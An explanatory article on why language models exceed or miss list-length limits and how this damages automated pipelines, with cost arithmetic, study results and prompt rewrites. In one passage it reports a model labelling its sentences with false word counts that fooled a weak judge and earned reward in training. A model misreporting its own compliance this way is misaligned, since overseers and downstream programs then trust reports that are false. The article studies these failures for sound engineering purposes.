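# When language models ignore limits on how many items to produce, and how to keep automated pipelines working

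## What it means for a model to ignore an output limit

A large language model is a program that replies to a request by continuing text. An *output limit* is an explicit instruction in the request about how much the reply should contain, such as "at most 7 items". Models often break these limits. This does little harm when a person reads the reply, but many replies now go straight to another program.

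Suppose a program asks a model to "List at most 7 sub-topics of coral reef decline." The model returns twelve lines: ocean warming, rising sea temperatures, ocean acidification, falling seawater pH, overfishing, excessive fishing pressure, polluted runoff, pollution washing in from land, coral disease, diseases that affect corals, coastal construction, and outbreaks of crown-of-thorns starfish. All twelve are accurate, but they contain only seven ideas, five of them stated twice. A human reader would notice the repetition and move on, but the program will process all twelve entries, even though its author planned for seven.

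*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy, which is whether the content is right, from compliance, which is whether the reply follows the rules set for it. A model can achieve either without the other, as in the coral list, which is accurate but non-compliant.

### How a list comes to an end

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the extended text. The vocabulary includes at least one *stop token*, which ends the reply when picked. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) describes the stop token as competing with ordinary words through the same mechanism, and warns against interpreting its selection as a purposeful decision.

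At every position, the model assigns some probability to stopping, which *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) defines as the sum of the probabilities of all the stop tokens. The remainder is the probability of continuing. In a list, the choice between stopping and continuing arises after each item. After the seventh item in plain text, for example, the model can start a new line with "8." or produce a stop token. In JSON, a text format that programs commonly use to exchange data, it can produce a comma or a closing bracket.

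The limit of seven is a few words earlier in the text, with no counter to enforce it. It works only by making the model more likely to close the list after the seventh item. If the probability of closing there is 80% and the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, one call in five produces an eighth item. Some software always takes the most probable token instead, so the list ends at the first point where closing scores higher than every way of continuing. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) tries to shorten replies by raising the score of the stop token, and it uses the gap in score between the highest-scoring token overall and the highest-scoring stop token.

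Training sets these probabilities in stages. A model first learns to predict text in general. *Instruction tuning* then trains it on instructions paired with good responses. *Rainbow Padding* (2025) notes that ordinary models learn to stop at the end token during this stage. They learn this from where the example responses end.

*Preference training* pushes a language model towards responses that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) list correctness, completeness, honesty and style among the things that make a response good, and describe the reward model as a proxy for how good a response is. If the reward model does not take the number of items into account, training with it cannot teach the language model to keep to a limit of seven.

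*Safety fine-tuning* teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Coral reefs are not a harmful topic, and listing an eighth sub-topic is not the kind of harm this training is meant to prevent.

### Caps, counts and near-duplicates

A *cap* is an output limit that sets only a maximum, such as "at most 7". An *exact count* sets one number, such as "exactly 7", and a *range* sets a minimum and a maximum, such as "between 5 and 7". A list of two items satisfies this cap but violates the exact count and the range. *Overshoot* is the number of items beyond the cap, so the coral list has an overshoot of five.

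Even recent models can come very close to an exact count and still miss it half the time. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Across the eleven models in their main analysis, under the plainest wording, 49.5% of answers had the right length, and the average error was only 0.71 words. The study counted words rather than list items, so the percentage does not transfer to lists.

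A *near-duplicate* is an item worded differently from another in the list that the next stage of processing would treat as the same. The *distinct count* is the number of items left after merging near-duplicates, which is seven for the coral list. Whether two items are near-duplicates depends on the next stage as well as on their wording. For example, "ocean warming" and "marine heatwaves" are one topic for a school handout but two for an oceanographer.

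Software that merges repeated items needs a rule for what counts as a repeat, and its results can differ from a person's judgment. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, found this when they checked their own scoring program, which treated two entries as repeats if their wording overlapped by at least 0.85. One model had restated an earlier entry with three extra words in front. The human checker called it a repeat, but the program counted it as distinct because the overlap was 0.67. A count of distinct items therefore means little unless the reader knows the merging rule.

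### The ways a list can fail

A model can ignore an output limit by producing too many items. According to dottxt's documentation for structured-output software, when nothing bounds a list, some requests return no items and others return dozens. Whether a reply has too many items also depends on what one counts. In a case from *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini had to give exactly three names for a dog as bullet points and also solve an arithmetic problem. It gave three names, then set out the arithmetic as four more bulleted lines, so the checking program found seven list items. Most people would say the model kept the limit on names, but any program that splits the reply at its bullets gets seven entries.

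Producing too few items is harder to notice than producing too many, because a short list never exceeds the limit. Barali and Paudel asked eight open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) to extract items from real documents, such as the requests in an email. In one comparison, every document held fewer items than the stated maximum, so the maximum should have made no difference. It shortened the lists by about half an item on average, and the share of true items left out rose from 17.0% to 20.9%. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) suggests that omissions and repeats occur together because a model that lists items freely has no principled criterion for when the list is complete.

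A list can also have the right number of items but be padded. Seven lines that contain four ideas will pass a check that only counts lines. Padding can be near-duplicates or text that doesn't belong in the list. Barali and Paudel gave a model an email containing one request and used a *schema* (a machine-readable description of the form an output must have) to ask for at least three. The model returned the request, a neighbouring sentence that asked for nothing, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". Across their documents with too few items, stating a minimum raised the share of lists with exactly that number of entries from 5.6% to 35.5%.

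A cap can have a milder version of the same effect. When the instruction included "up to" a number, 42.7% of lists had more entries than the document had true items, compared with 34.5% when it included no number. The capped lists were shorter on average, but more of them contained filler. The wording of the instruction also changed, so the number may not explain the whole difference. Still, some models are likely to treat the seven in "at most 7" as a target.

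Most of that filler was text copied from the document. A request for sub-topics includes no document to copy from, so the filler has to come from somewhere else. Barali and Paudel summarise a 2024 experiment by Ivgi and colleagues, who asked models to recall 25 facts when at most 10 existed. The models listed correct facts first, then invented ones, then repetitions.

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*. They asked Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest of the four Gemma 4 models they tested, to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly correct, but entries 48 to 88 all read "Volans". The numbering was correct all the way to 88, so the list still had the right number of items.

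Some lists do not end until something outside the model cuts them off. Lazaridis and colleagues also describe replies that end up repeating a short phrase until the token budget runs out. Counting both kinds of repetition, their detector flagged 46 of 384 replies from the unmodified Gemma 4 models on prompts that asked for long factual lists. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes the same behavior in deployed systems, where only an external maximum stops the loop.

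That maximum counts tokens, not items, so a list of seven long sub-topics may not fit within it even if a list of thirty short ones does. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, every successful reply from the company's Claude models includes a field set to "end_turn" if the model finished by itself and "max_tokens" if it hit the maximum. Hitting the maximum doesn't produce an error, so a program that ignores the field treats a cut-off list as complete.

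The last failure is a false statement that the reply kept the limit. Barak and colleagues print an example from a training experiment in which the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count in brackets after each sentence, but the three sentences labelled (12), (18) and (12) have 11, 19 and 20 words in the printed version. The model's reasoning before the letter included the remark "We should approximate but may not be exact." The model that judged the answers during training was also poor at counting, so the labels were enough to mislead it, and training rewarded them. A line such as "here are 7 distinct sub-topics" at the end of a list is no more reliable than those labels, so the program has to count the items itself.

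### Losing count, or giving more than the request allowed

A model told to produce at most seven items might produce twelve for two different reasons. It may have failed to keep an accurate count of the items it had written, or the count may have been available and continuing the list was still more probable than stopping. The second case can be described as the model "choosing" to give more, as long as the word means nothing beyond this.

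The reply sometimes helps show whether the model lost count or was inclined to give more. In a numbered list, the model receives the earlier item numbers as input at every step, so losing count is a poor explanation for a line that begins "8." when the instruction was to stop at seven. Items in a JSON list aren't numbered, so the model may have lost count. The direction of the errors also helps, because a model that loses count should sometimes produce too few items and sometimes too many, while one inclined to give more should produce too many.

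Recent models can count short lists accurately. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion parameters or more counted the items in lists of up to 20 with at least 94% accuracy. Older models did much worse, but Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) found in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* that when a model's answer was wrong, the correct count could usually still be recovered from its internal state. Both studies had models count a list already in the prompt, which is easier to set up than testing whether a model keeps count while writing a list.

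Some evidence suggests more directly that a model can notice a limit and continue past it. Barali and Paudel let one model, Qwen3.5-9B, write out its reasoning before answering. In 88 to 89% of the replies where it padded the list, the model had noted in its reasoning that the document held too few items.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with strict constraints and then pressed them over several turns with requests such as "Add one more component." When asked separately to restate the constraints, the models did so almost perfectly. Yet many conversations ended in a proposal that broke a constraint the model had just restated correctly, from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. An AI judge produced these figures, and it classed most of the breaches as stretched constraints rather than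 plain violations. The experiment also differs from one with an output limit because its users were asking for more, while someone who sets a limit is not. Still, the result rules out, for these cases, the explanation that the models no longer had access to the rule.

Developers treat a model's tendency to give more than requested as adjustable. Anthropic's 2025 guide *Claude 4 best practices* told customers who missed the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier Claude models that they might have to request it, because the company had trained the newer models to follow instructions more precisely. OpenAI's 2024 *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among its defaults. Thoroughness conflicts with a length limit when a topic has more parts than the limit allows.

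### A pipeline that builds a tree

The coral list matters more inside a *pipeline*, a chain of automated steps, or *stages*, in which each takes the previous one's output as its input. The example pipeline used from here on researches a broad topic by dividing it up. It sends the model the topic with an instruction to list at most 7 sub-topics. The items that come back form the first level of a tree. The pipeline then runs the same prompt with each item as the topic to get the second level, and does this once more to get the third. Each third-level item then gets one research call, costing $0.50, in which a model researches that sub-topic and writes up its findings.

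This design is ordinary. GPT Researcher's *Deep Research*, an open-source tool, explores a topic as a tree in much the same way. One setting controls the number of paths at each level (4 by default), and another controls the number of levels (2 by default).

In the example, the developer planned for seven items per call, but the model returns twelve every time, seven of them distinct. No stage checks a list's length before passing it on, so the pipeline also expands each extra item on the first two levels as a topic.

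## What happens to later stages when the limit is broken

In the example pipeline, five extra items per list raise the research bill from $171.50 to $864, and the program reports no error. Other pipelines crash, mislabel their data or produce conclusions based on repeated items, depending on what the next stage does with the list. Most of the damage described below raises no error, so people are less likely to notice it.

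### How extra items multiply

If every call returns *k* items and the tree has *d* levels, the last level holds *k*^*d* items. With the planned seven items and three levels, that is 7^3 = 343 research calls. If every call returns *m* items instead, the last level is (*m*/*k*)^*d* times as large. With twelve items, that is (12/7)^3, or about five times as large.

| Items per call | Calls that produce lists | Third-level items | Research cost |
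|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 343 | $171.50 |
| 8 | 73 | 512 | $256.00 |
| 12 | 157 | 1,728 | $864.00 |
| 30 | 931 | 27,000 | $13,500.00 |

Even one extra item per call adds 49% to the bill.

Much of the extra money pays for repeated research. If only seven of every twelve items are distinct, the 1,728 third-level items cover 343 distinct topics. The other 1,385 calls, or 80%, are repeats and cost $692.50. Some topics are also repeated more than others. If every list in the tree includes five of its seven ideas twice, as the coral list does, a topic doubled at all three levels gets 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 research calls. That happens to 125 of the 343 topics, while only 8 topics get a single call.

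The 80% figure assumes that "ocean warming" and "rising sea temperatures" lead to the same seven ideas when the pipeline expands them separately. Two real lists would probably differ a little, so some of the 1,385 calls would produce new ideas. The planned 343 calls may also include repeats, because separate branches can overlap even when every list keeps to seven items. For example, "polluted runoff" and "coastal construction" might both lead to sediment.

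None of this raises an error, because every call succeeds and every item is a sensible topic. The operator may not notice the problem until the bill is higher than expected.

A single long list costs more the earlier it occurs in the tree. If the first call returns twelve items and all later calls return seven, the pipeline makes 245 extra research calls, costing $122.50. The same overshoot in one of the seven calls that expand first-level items adds 35 research calls, or $17.50. In one of the 49 calls below those, it adds five, or $2.50, which is 1/49 of the extra cost when the first call overshoots.

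### Why a small violation rate spoils most runs

A run that goes to plan needs 1 + 7 + 49 = 57 calls to build the tree. Suppose each call keeps the limit 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 57 keep it is 0.95^57, or about 5%. At 99% per call, the chance is still only 56%. For 95% of runs to have no violations, each call would have to keep the limit about 99.9% of the time.

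Most of those imperfect runs add little cost, however. A violation rate of 5% means about three violations among the 57 planned calls, and most of them fall at the bottom of the tree, where they cost least. If every violating call returns twelve items, the average call returns 7.25, and the average run makes about 381 research calls. That costs roughly $190, or 11% over plan. This may be acceptable to a developer who only wants to control spending, but not to one whose next stage needs every list to be the right length.

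The 5% figure also depends on the calls being independent, which they probably aren't, since they share a model and a prompt and their topics are related. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) gives similar reasons for not treating attempts in a pipeline as independent, because retries follow failures and later stages run only after earlier ones succeed. When violations cluster, more runs have none and the remaining runs have more of them. At the extreme, each run would either keep every limit or break every limit, so 95% of runs would cost $171.50 and 5% would cost $864.

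Verma's experiment also gives an idea of the extra work involved when a program does check every output. The pipeline had three stages, which identified the entities in a question, gathered facts about them and wrote an answer. The prompts stated a schema that limited the length of text fields and the number of items in lists. If a reply broke the schema, the program sent the error back to the model and tried again, up to three more times.

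A perfect run took three attempts. On one of the two question sets, the average ranged from 3.04 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 7.96 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of Haiku's excess came from a formatting error unrelated to limits. All 475 of its first attempts wrapped the JSON in code-block markers, which the program rejected.

Limits did determine which runs failed completely. Of Haiku's 166 runs, 24 never finished, and in all of them the last error was a text field over its maximum length. The same field was already too long in the first attempt, but the error message mentioned only a JSON problem, so an error message may not show the broken limit behind it. These were limits on characters, so the failure rates do not apply to lists of items. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke length limits 18 times, always in a text field and never by putting too many items in a list.

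### Too many agents at once

An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as web search. In some research systems, a lead agent divides a question into tasks and starts one subagent for each, so the number of tasks determines how many subagents run.

Anthropic described such a system in June 2025. Early versions made errors such as "spawning 50 subagents for simple queries" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the later system, the lead agent starts three to five subagents in parallel. If each subagent does a similar amount of work, running fifty costs at least ten times as much as running three to five. Anthropic found that even in normal use, multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as chats.

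The quoted passage doesn't mention any limit on how many agents the lead agent could start, so it is evidence that models can start far too many agents, but not that they break a stated limit when they do.

Extra agents do not normally raise an error, though a provider's rate limit may reject some requests if too many arrive at once. Parallel agents also leave less time to intervene, because fifty of them are all running before the first result comes back. The example pipeline builds its tree level by level, so a person watching could stop it after the second level, when 144 items have appeared instead of 49.

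Extra agents can also get in the way of the others. Anthropic's list of early errors includes agents "distracting each other with excessive updates". Unnecessary tool calls that send an email or create a customer record leave something to undo, while an unnecessary search only wastes money.

### When the list does not fit

Suppose the example pipeline allows at most 1,000 output tokens per call and asks for a one-sentence description with every sub-topic, so each item takes 60 tokens. The first 16 items take 960 tokens, so the reply stops 40 tokens into item 17.

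If the list is in JSON, it now lacks its closing bracket and does not parse. The program gets an error and loses the whole reply, including the sixteen complete items. This is one of the few cases where breaking the limit produces an error, but it happens only with very long lists. A list of thirty items would need 1,800 tokens, while seven need 420 and twelve need 720, so a developer whose test lists never exceed twelve items would not see the error.

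The same cut can go unnoticed in plain text. A program that splits the reply at line breaks gets sixteen complete items and a fragment, and passes the fragment on as another topic. Some programs repair damaged JSON by adding the missing brackets, which also hides the error. A program can detect the cut by checking the stop reason returned with the reply.

Resending the same request may not help. In all 24 Haiku runs that never finished, the field that was too long on the first attempt was too long on every later attempt.

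The error can also be hard to interpret. In one of Verma's calls, Claude Sonnet 5 used all 4,096 available tokens and returned an empty reply, which the program classified as a parsing error. Anyone reading only the error log would look for malformed JSON. Verma had not logged the stop reason, but the record is consistent with the model running out of tokens before it began its visible answer.

### Labels that attach to the wrong inputs

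Many pipelines put several inputs into one call so that they send the instructions once per call instead of once per input. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking four classification questions about each of 100,000 texts. Sending one text and one question at a time takes 400,000 calls. Putting 25 texts and all four questions in each call reduces this to 4,000 calls and saves over 80% of the token costs.

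A batch like this needs exactly one label per input, so one hundred inputs need one hundred labels. The program often matches labels to inputs by position.

Suppose the example pipeline sends 100 sub-topics in one call and asks whether each is a local or a global cause of reef decline. The model labels sub-topic 20 twice and returns 101 labels. Sub-topic 21 then receives the extra label for sub-topic 20, and each of the 79 sub-topics after it also receives the label meant for the one before it, so 80 labels are attached to the wrong inputs.

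The result can look like ordinary inaccuracy. If the two labels are equally common and in random order, about 40 of the 80 shifted labels will be right by chance. Someone checking the labels would find about 60% correct and might conclude that the model is bad at the task.

Whether this raises an error depends on the code. Python's standard function for pairing two lists, `zip`, silently drops the extra label unless the programmer sets `strict=True`. A program that compares 101 with 100 will detect the mismatch, but the count doesn't show which label is extra. *OverPrompt* (2023), an early paper on putting several inputs into one ChatGPT call, notes that simple rules can repair most formatting problems afterwards, but not a mismatch in count. Its solution was to have the model return each label with the index of its input.

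Counting labels also misses a reply that skips one input and labels another twice. The reply still has 100 labels, but every label between the two mistakes is in the wrong place. The annotation pipeline in *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026) catches this by requiring an ID in every row of the reply. It sends 30 sentences at a time, and if the number of rows is wrong or the IDs do not match the input order, it rejects the batch and tries again.

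In *Optimizing Estonian TV Subtitles with Semi-supervised Learning and LLMs*, Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2025) had language models correct subtitles in chunks of 40 numbered blocks. Their prompt forbade changes to the block numbers and timestamps, but the models often failed to reproduce them exactly. The program therefore compared the numbers and timestamps in each reply with the originals, asked for a correction if they differed, and kept the original subtitle after more than three failures.

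Batches go wrong much more often with some models and tasks than with others. Pipal and colleagues tested eight models on 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000, with labels returned as a JSON list in input order. For six of the models, accuracy at 100 tweets per batch was within two percentage points of their accuracy on single tweets. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, and many of their replies did not parse. Shifted labels could cause such a drop, but the paper does not report how many lists had the wrong length.

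*Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) reports serious failures in much smaller batches. With ten texts per prompt, gpt-5.5 gave unusable output for 68% of the texts in one political science task. Gemma 4 26B reached 72% on another task, and Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 51%. These are the study's worst cases, and batching usually worked. With one text per prompt, only 0.064% of outputs were unusable across all models and tasks. "Unusable" covers invalid JSON and forbidden labels as well as replies of the wrong shape.

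Hilbig's percentages include only failures that the program detected. A well-formed list with shifted labels would count as usable and lower the accuracy score. But batching had very little effect on the average score of usable outputs from the five local models, so undetected shifts were probably rare in that study.

### Repeats that change the result

Repeated items distort any later stage that relies on counts, without raising an error. Suppose the example pipeline ends with a ranking of the causes of reef decline by how many write-ups mention them. A topic that received eight research calls will outrank one that received a single call, so the ranking partly reflects which ideas the model happened to phrase in more than one way.

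The same thing happens when a pipeline produces training data, because a model trained on the data sees repeated text more often. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) measured repetition in the output of a pipeline that used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to extract diagnoses, medications, questions and answers, and other items from 167,034 patient case reports. Of the 2.51 billion tokens in the output, only 10.9% were unique content, 79.4% were redundant, and the rest were identifiers and similar labels.

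The redundancy had two causes. The larger was that the pipeline, by design, attached text from the patient's report to each extracted item. On average, a report appeared 42.8 times, in whole or in part, within one patient's output, and these copies made up 67.5% of all tokens. Another 11.9% came from the model, which wrote the same sentences and phrases for different patients. Such repeats made up 70.6% of the tokens in its recommendations but almost none in the patient summaries, where each patient got exactly one.

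This study shows how the number of items can inflate a dataset, though it doesn't measure the damage from exceeding an output limit because no model in it did so. When every item carries a copy of its source, five extra items mean five extra copies, and patients with long lists get more weight than patients with short ones. Each record looked normal on its own, so a reviewer who read a sample would not have noticed the inflation.

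Lazem and Teahan also tested whether the repetition did any harm. They trained one copy of a small medical language model on the raw data and another on the same amount of text with the repeats removed. They measured how well each copy recognised disease names in two sets of texts annotated by people. Removing the repeats raised the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.672 to 0.701 on one set and from 0.603 to 0.617 on the other. These gains are modest, given that nearly four-fifths of the raw data was redundant. The researchers had expected rare diseases to benefit most, but found no reliable effect for them.

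When the items are categories, near-duplicates split a topic's document count instead of inflating it. If a classifier can choose between "ocean warming" and "rising sea temperatures", each gets only some of the documents, and the topic looks smaller than it is.

In *LLMTaxo*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recorded how many categories a model can produce without a shared list of topics. They asked two models, Zephyr and GPT-4o mini, to assign a broad, a medium and a detailed topic to factual claims from social media, one claim per call. One version of the prompt contained examples but no list of topics, and the other added a short starter list. The table gives the number of different broad topics.

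| Subject | Claims | Zephyr, no list | Zephyr, with list | GPT-4o mini, no list | GPT-4o mini, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | 8,103 | 839 | 125 | 1,028 | 12 |
| Climate change | 14,408 | 1,046 | 124 | 1,668 | 8 |
| Cybersecurity | 5,731 | 377 | 126 | 688 | 12 |

The starter list helped much less at the most detailed level. For cybersecurity, GPT-4o mini still produced 4,887 detailed topics for 5,731 claims, so most topics must have covered only one claim. The researchers then grouped rare topics under "Other". Human evaluators of the resulting taxonomies still complained of overlaps such as "Vaccine Mandates" and "COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates", which mean the same thing in a collection entirely about COVID-19 vaccines.

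Both models are old and small by current standards, and newer ones may choose more consistent names. But part of the problem would remain with any model, because without a shared list, no call has access to the topics that other calls have produced. A cap on each call therefore cannot prevent repeats between calls, including between the 49 separate lists that make up the third level of the example tree. *PromptMTopic* (Prakash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in topics that ChatGPT extracted from internet memes, one meme at a time. The prompt specified unique topics only, but the combined results included "occupation", "job search", "labour" and "employment".

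Fixing the number of categories in advance does not make them distinct either. *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models* (Peng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025; later renamed *Topic Over Source*) used an algorithm to sort 591 million documents into exactly 300 groups. GPT-4o then gave each group a topic name of at most three words. The researchers found that many topics overlapped and some were much broader than others. They had GPT-4o merge the 300 topics into 12.

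The researchers needed clean categories because they used them to choose the training text for a new language model. Their method gives a chosen topic, such as science, 30% of the text and leaves 70% for all other topics. If science had appeared under two names and the researchers had raised the share of only one, the method would have reduced the share of the other along with everything else.

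## Writing the limit into the prompt, and how far wording helps

Rewording the prompt is the cheapest way to reduce these failures, because it needs no new code and no change of model. Suppose the full prompt in the example pipeline reads like this:

> You are an expert research assistant. Be comprehensive and detailed. List at most 7 sub-topics of coral reef decline. Keep it concise.

A person would find the cap clear enough. But the prompt leaves several things open, and parts of it work against the cap.

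### Stating a limit that a program could check

One test of an output limit is whether a programmer could write code to check that a reply meets it, without guessing what the prompt's author meant. Even "At most 7 sub-topics" would leave the programmer with questions.

The prompt should define what counts as one sub-topic by tying each to something visible, such as a numbered line. Otherwise, a model may put three bullets under each heading, and a program that counts bullets will get the wrong number, as it did with o4-mini's three dog names.

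It can be unclear whether a limit applies to each topic or to the whole reply. The example pipeline avoids this ambiguity because it sends one topic per call. If the developer later put all seven first-level topics into one call to save money, the same wording could permit 7 sub-topics or 49.

Without "at most", "7 sub-topics" could mean a maximum or an exact count. Even with "at most", the prompt should say that a shorter list is fine, because some models seem to treat a cap as a target. "At most 7" also permits an empty list, which may be the right answer for a topic too narrow to divide, so the code has to handle that case.

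The prompt also needs to define duplicates. The next stage spends $0.50 researching each item, so two items are duplicates if one research write-up would cover both. A program can't check this as easily as it can count lines, but the model and any later merging step can at least use the same definition.

A stronger prompt would be:

> Topic: coral reef decline
>
> Divide this topic into sub-topics. Each one will get its own research report.
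>
> If one report would cover two sub-topics, list only one of them. For example, "road accidents" and "traffic collisions" are the same sub-topic.
>
> If the topic has more than 7 distinct sub-topics, keep the 7 most important and leave out the rest. If it has fewer, list fewer.
>
> Write one sub-topic per numbered line, with nothing before or after the list. Your reply must contain at most 7 numbered lines.

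The new version drops "be comprehensive and detailed", which conflicts with the cap, and "keep it concise", which contains no number. It explains what will happen to each item, so the model has some basis for judging how broad a sub-topic should be. The example of a repeat comes from an unrelated subject because the model might copy an example about reefs into the list.

The prompt includes an instruction to leave out some parts of a topic that has too many, rather than combine them. Combining them could produce lines such as "pollution, disease and overfishing", which count as one item and get one research call but contain three topics. The limit comes last in the prompt, specifies the unit being counted, and explicitly applies to the reply.

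The evidence for these changes comes from related tasks, mostly about words and sentences rather than list items.

### Instructions that conflict

When a topic has more than seven parts, as coral reef decline probably does, "be comprehensive" encourages a model to list more items than "at most 7" allows. The model can still follow both instructions by using seven broad items to cover the whole topic.

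*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes conflicting constraints as common in complex prompts. One likely reason is that different people write different parts. A company's system message (standing instructions that come before the user's request) might call for thorough answers, while the prompt for one task sets a cap. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives an example of direct conflict from an existing benchmark, in which the system message requires at least 10 sentences and the user wants fewer than 5.

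When two instructions conflict, models tend to follow the later one. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed conflicting instructions inside realistic text, including a developer's prompt of about 200 words, a user request and a file returned by a tool. In 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the model followed the later instruction more than half the time. When the developer's instruction came first, the gpt-oss models followed it 76 to 85% of the time on its own but only 46 to 70% of the time inside the longer text, possibly because it was then a single sentence in the middle of a long prompt.

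A model is therefore more likely to ignore a cap in a long system message if a later message asks for thoroughness. The best remedy is to remove the conflict. A developer who cannot edit the other text can put the cap at the end and add that it overrides any request for completeness, but that sentence may not be enough. *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of such conflicts, concludes that prompt engineering is too superficial a fix and that models need dedicated training.

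The kind of instruction also matters. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) included 444 prompts whose rules no reply could satisfy together. Some required a word such as "telephone" and also banned the letter "e". In these conflicts, models followed the rule requiring a word 73% of the time and never followed the ban on a letter. A cap is somewhat like the ban because it applies throughout the reply, whereas each extra sub-topic is one concrete thing to include. This comparison is speculative, but it gives another reason not to leave the model to settle the conflict.

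### Too many instructions at once

A prompt can also fail because it contains too many instructions, even if they are all compatible. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called IFScale. Twenty models each wrote business reports that had to include between 10 and 500 specified keywords, with one instruction per keyword, and a program searched each report for the words.

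With 10 instructions, every model followed at least 92% of them. With 500, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed 68.9%, and Llama 4 Scout followed 6.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed nearly perfect up to about 150 instructions before dropping, GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and Llama 4 Scout was down to 54.4% at 50. When models failed at high counts, they mostly left out the required keyword instead of using a variant of it.

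Few prompts that ask for a list contain 150 instructions, so IFScale alone gives developers little reason to worry. Its instructions are also easy to follow, because each is satisfied once its keyword appears in the report, whereas a model can break a cap at any point until the list ends.

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) studied smaller numbers of instructions and measured how often a reply followed all of them. Its ManyIFEval benchmark adds between 1 and 10 compatible instructions, on matters such as keywords, length and bullet points, to each of 216 writing tasks, and checks the replies with code. All ten models did worse as the number of instructions rose. In one set of results, the share of replies that followed every instruction fell from 57.4% with five instructions to 21.3% at a higher count. GPT-4o, judging the same replies, put these figures at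 81.5% and 65.7%, so a developer who relies on a model to check the rules may miss much of the decline.

Harada and colleagues also built a test for computer code. One of its style rules sets a maximum number of characters per line, which is similar to a cap on the number of items. When this was the only style rule in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With five other style rules in the prompt, the rates dropped to 20% and 2%.

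Vasileva tested 15 newer models on combinations of 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types such as including a given word or writing an exact number of sentences. Programs checked the replies. With *k* constraints, the average chance of passing any one of them was about 72% × 0.922^(*k*−1), so each added constraint lowered it by about 8% of its previous value.

The chance of passing every constraint fell much faster. With eight constraints, models passed each one about 41% of the time but all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, passed every constraint less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer.

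Vasileva found that failures within a reply were nearly independent, so the chance of complete success is roughly the product of the separate chances. Eight chances of 41% would multiply to less than 0.1%, but 41% is an average across strong and weak models, and the strong ones probably account for most of the complete successes.

Models followed counting rules much less often when prompts also contained other constraints. They always wrote the right number of sentences when that was the only constraint, but did so just 54% of the time across all prompts that included it. For paragraphs, the rate fell from 100% to 40%.

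These results probably understate how well models follow an ordinary list prompt. Many of the constraints are puzzles, such as avoiding a letter, and some failures came from refusals or a low output limit. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts they failed. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its output limit was raised from 4,096 tokens to 16,384. Newer models may also handle more constraints, since GPT-5.2 fell below 50% at two constraints and GPT-5.5 only at seven.

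The rewritten prompt is clearer than the original but has more rules, and each added rule may make the model less likely to keep the cap. If code can apply a rule afterwards, such as removing an introductory sentence, the developer can leave that rule out of the prompt. Telling the model to plan first is no substitute for a shorter prompt, because it did not help in Vasileva's tests.

### Examples and earlier replies that show longer lists

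If a prompt states a limit of seven items but includes a sample list of ten, the model may produce ten, because language models readily continue patterns in their input.

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested what happens when a pattern in a conversation contradicts an instruction. They told 13 models to answer every question in a certain way, such as with "USA". They then inserted between 1 and 50 earlier turns in which the assistant appeared to have done something else, such as answering "EU". Other versions used full replies. In one, the instruction was to translate into Russian, but the turns that followed showed translations into French.

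Averaged over conversation lengths, the 13 models followed the instruction 27% of the time with fixed phrases and 43% with full replies. After three contrary turns, only six of them still followed the fixed-phrase instruction more than half the time. Scores on fixed phrases ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. General ability did not predict these scores.

Two of the models also ran in a version that reasons in writing before it answers. Both followed the instruction far more often with reasoning:

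| Model | Fixed phrases | Full replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 64% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Hermes-4 70B, with reasoning | 68% | 60% |

Reasoning did not solve the problem completely. Hermes-4 sometimes worked out correctly that it should follow the instruction and then continued the pattern anyway.

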